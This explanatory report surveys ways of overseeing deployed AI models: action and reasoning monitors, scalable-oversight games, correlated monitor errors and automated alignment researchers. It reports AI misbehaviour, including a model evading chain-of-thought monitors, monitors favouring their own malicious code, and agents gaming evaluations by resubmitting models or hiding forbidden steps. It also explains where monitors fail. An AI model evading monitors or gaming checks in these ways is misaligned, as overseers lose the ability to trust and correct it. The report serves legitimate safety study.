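Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already has in production, including output filters and off switches, but Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly with five.

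| Job | Already in use | Still a proposal or an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Monitor models read AI agents' actions and written reasoning | A cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer |
| Enforcing | Software blocks an action, filters an answer or suspends a model | Controls that would hold against a state running its own copy |
| Repairing | People retrain models, often with AI feedback | AI agents find and test the repairs |
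| Revising the rules | People change them after tests and incidents | Software rewrites its own policy |

### Training a model on another model's feedback

An AI system can begin supervising another during training. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This is slow and expensive. In 2022 Anthropic introduced an alternative called Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

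The process has two stages. In the first, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it. If a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, for example, the model might first explain how, then note that this would invade the partner's privacy, and rewrite the answer to decline. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and developers use those choices in further training.

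*The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the method with showing that principles can replace continuous human judgement. People still write the principles but no longer have to judge every answer. However, if the feedback model misreads a principle, it will repeat the mistake across a large amount of training data.

A less capable model can sometimes teach a more capable one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 pairs of models, training the stronger model in each pair on labels from the weaker one. The stronger model gained more when the two were less alike, probably because the weaker one was then more likely to be right where the stronger one was wrong.

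### Monitors that read actions

Training doesn't prevent every mistake, so developers also check what deployed models do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can delete files and change servers. Users used to have to approve each risky action, and they approved almost all of them. In "auto mode", a monitor model approves or blocks these actions instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI monitor that can block an agent's actions. Routine actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For the rest, a quick check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower one reasons through the flagged cases. The monitor sees the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. Anthropic's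 staff wrote the default rules, and users can adapt them.

In Anthropic's tests, this monitor mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous ones. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

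Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later comparison of the monitor with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

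The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. But those problems don't easily explain such a wide gap. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

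Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios, partly because many of those actions never reached the monitor. Both results could be right, because a vague instruction is harder to judge than an obviously dangerous command. The monitor may be good at spotting obvious danger but poor at working out what a user meant to allow.

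### Monitors that read reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads these steps may find a harmful plan before the model carries it out, but only if the text reflects how the model decides. Ansari considered 12 combinations of an adversary's skill and role, and judged such monitoring adequate against only two.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI called the decline "substantial" in its technical report, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

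In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the monitors that raised those flags relied on written reasoning, some of the drop could be misbehaviour that had become harder to see. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade. It concluded that developers need ways to check models besides reading their reasoning, and it added monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools.

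Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about rivals taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The companies face a collective-action problem because each can gain an advantage by adopting a more efficient design that makes reasoning harder to read.

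### When the supervised model outgrows its supervisor

A monitor may also fail because the other model is more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having language models play four games, with one side acting as overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the opponent's score in a game is *g* points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is

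1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*g*/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, that is 1/11, or about 9%. General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers also estimated how a model's skill on each side of the game rose with its general ability. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable overall.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
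|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work best, but a judge guessing at random would be right about half the time. The games are also simplified, since pretending to escape is very different from escaping, and the hidden functions were simpler than real ones. *The Oversight Game* cites work by other researchers that found the same general pattern, in which weak models could judge stronger ones up to a point but failed when the gap grew too large.

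The estimates already account for a possible remedy, a chain of overseers in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar idea for training, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences help train more capable ones. Each step is easier because the gap in capability is smaller, but every step has to succeed.

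A simplified version of Engels and colleagues' model shows the trade-off. Suppose that the total gap is 400 points, that skill on both sides rises point for point with general ability, and that the overseer has a built-in advantage of *A* points because the task favours checking over cheating. With *n* equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

[1 ÷ (1 + 10^((400/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ.

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage |
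|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Each extra step of supervision makes failure more likely when the supervisor has no advantage over the system it checks. When the advantage is large, a second step helps but a third does not. Finding tasks that are easier to check than to cheat at would therefore help a developer more than adding steps.

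### Why a second monitor may add little

Developers can also have two monitors check the same action. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But some actions are hard for any monitor to judge. If each monitor misses a share *p* of cases and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the result for independent monitors, and the second is the covariance, which measures how far the misses tend to occur together. With *p* = 0.10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the calculation is

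0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.055.

The two monitors would miss 5.5% of dangerous actions, more than five times as many as if they were independent.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 21% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Adding more monitors may not solve the problem. Suppose that one in 19 dangerous actions gets past every monitor, and that each monitor independently misses 5% of the rest. Each monitor would then miss 10% overall, and the misses of any two would have a correlation of 0.5, as in the example above. A hundred such monitors together would still miss about 5.3% of dangerous actions.

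Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only two percentage points more often than models from different companies, so choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a company raised agreement by about seven points and sharing an underlying design raised it by about eight.

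*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures something closer to the correlation in the formula than agreement on wrong exam answers. Three models from different developers made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Nobody has shown that safety monitors' misses are as closely correlated as these forecast errors, but if they were, a second monitor would catch only about a fifth of what the first one missed.

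Models also favour others that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. As models became more capable, their mistakes also became more alike.

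A model can be more lenient still with its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier contribution to the conversation. Only telling a model that it had written something had little effect. In one test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve code written on malicious instructions when the code appeared as its own earlier contribution. In another, a model ranked a working program above a faulty one 99% of the time when it judged the code in a fresh conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and judged the code in a single response.

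Developers can avoid much of this bias by having the monitor judge each action in a fresh conversation. They also need to test self-monitoring on actions the model has just taken. Khullar and colleagues found that ready-made examples from people or other models often failed to reveal the bias, so a developer who tested only on those would overestimate the monitor's reliability.

### AI agents that repair other models

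A monitor can block a bad action, but the model may try something similar later. An automated researcher looks for a way to retrain the model so that it stops trying. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment with ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The work came largely from Anthropic and used the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

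For each kind of failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, openly available model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agents knew which tests the program used but never saw the questions. They shared their results with one another.

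The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that rose from 40% to 70% had closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the shares closed on each test using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root matching the number of tests. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't win by fixing only the easiest part of a problem. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

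For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model on a further test the agents had not known about. Methods chosen for that test also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% in a behaviour audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

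The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. But each researcher submitted an idea after at most eight hours and could not test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of those attempts would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison of people and machines.

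They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it tried to imitate the tests or hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that approved their code, and the review of suspected cheating. If these shared blind spots, the true rate would be higher.

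Nobody has yet tested whether the repairs last through extensive further training. The half-hour experiments also suited failures that appear quickly. A problem that emerges only after an agent has worked for several days would take much longer to reproduce and fix, so Chen and colleagues worry that safety could improve more slowly than capability.

### Who checks the checker?

If an AI monitor needs checking, so does any AI that checks it. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece posted by a user on a European Commission forum, argues that this makes automated oversight hollow. The monitor is often the same model as the system it watches, so a weakness in one is likely to be in the other. The post offers no measurements, but research on shared errors supports this point. The post goes too far when it argues that making the models themselves reliable is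 the only lasting answer, since an imperfect check can still prevent a good deal of harm. The regress can also stop if some of the checks don't depend on another model's opinion.

Human spot checks are the obvious way to check an AI monitor independently. In Anthropic's experiment, the correlation between the testers' misses and the monitor's was only about 0.09, so the testers were a nearly independent check. But they were not very attentive, and caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands the monitor missed. People may do better with fewer and more important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests to approve single actions, although some of that difference may be because more of the plans were unsatisfactory. *Confirmation bias* notes that the benefit of combining people with AI depends heavily on the task.

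A few careful reviewers could check a random sample of the actions a monitor had approved. If one in 1,000 of those actions was dangerous, the reviewers would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is feasible only if they stay attentive throughout.

Testers can directly measure how much a monitor misses by planting test cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work, and Anthropic's engineers strengthened the auto mode monitor in response. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This method can't show how often the monitor misses kinds of attacks that the testers didn't think to plant.

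Monitors of different origin should share fewer errors, but the studies of language models suggest that changing the supplier is not enough. Giving the monitors different information may help more. A monitor that sees only actions can still catch a model that hides its intentions, while one that reads the model's reasoning may find a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary but gives no figure for how much they would miss together.

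The last safeguard is a target that the system can't change. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the computer's operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test, and each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result. Change control plans for medical software similarly fix the test in advance. A fixed target makes some kinds of cheating much harder, but it can still be poorly chosen. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their gains did not carry over to other tests, as Goodhart's law would predict.

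### Who decides what counts as a failure?

All these methods work best on failures that somebody has already described. People chose the ten failures in the August experiment and the tests that measured them. If nobody has written a test for a problem, an automated researcher has nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that software could predict new failures or build a test from a few examples. That would save time, but someone would still have to decide that the behaviour in those examples was wrong.

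The decision can be difficult even in everyday work. In one of the cases that Anthropic's monitor had trouble judging, a user asked an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The monitor could identify the danger, but not how much the user had meant to allow, because the technical facts alone did not establish that.

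In that case the monitor could have asked the user. But no single user can decide how much a model should help with research that might cure a disease or cause an epidemic, because other people would bear much of the risk. People at the companies now write most of the rules that monitors apply, and outsiders can at least ask them to explain a change. Software that could rewrite those rules by itself might reduce recorded violations by narrowing what counts as one.
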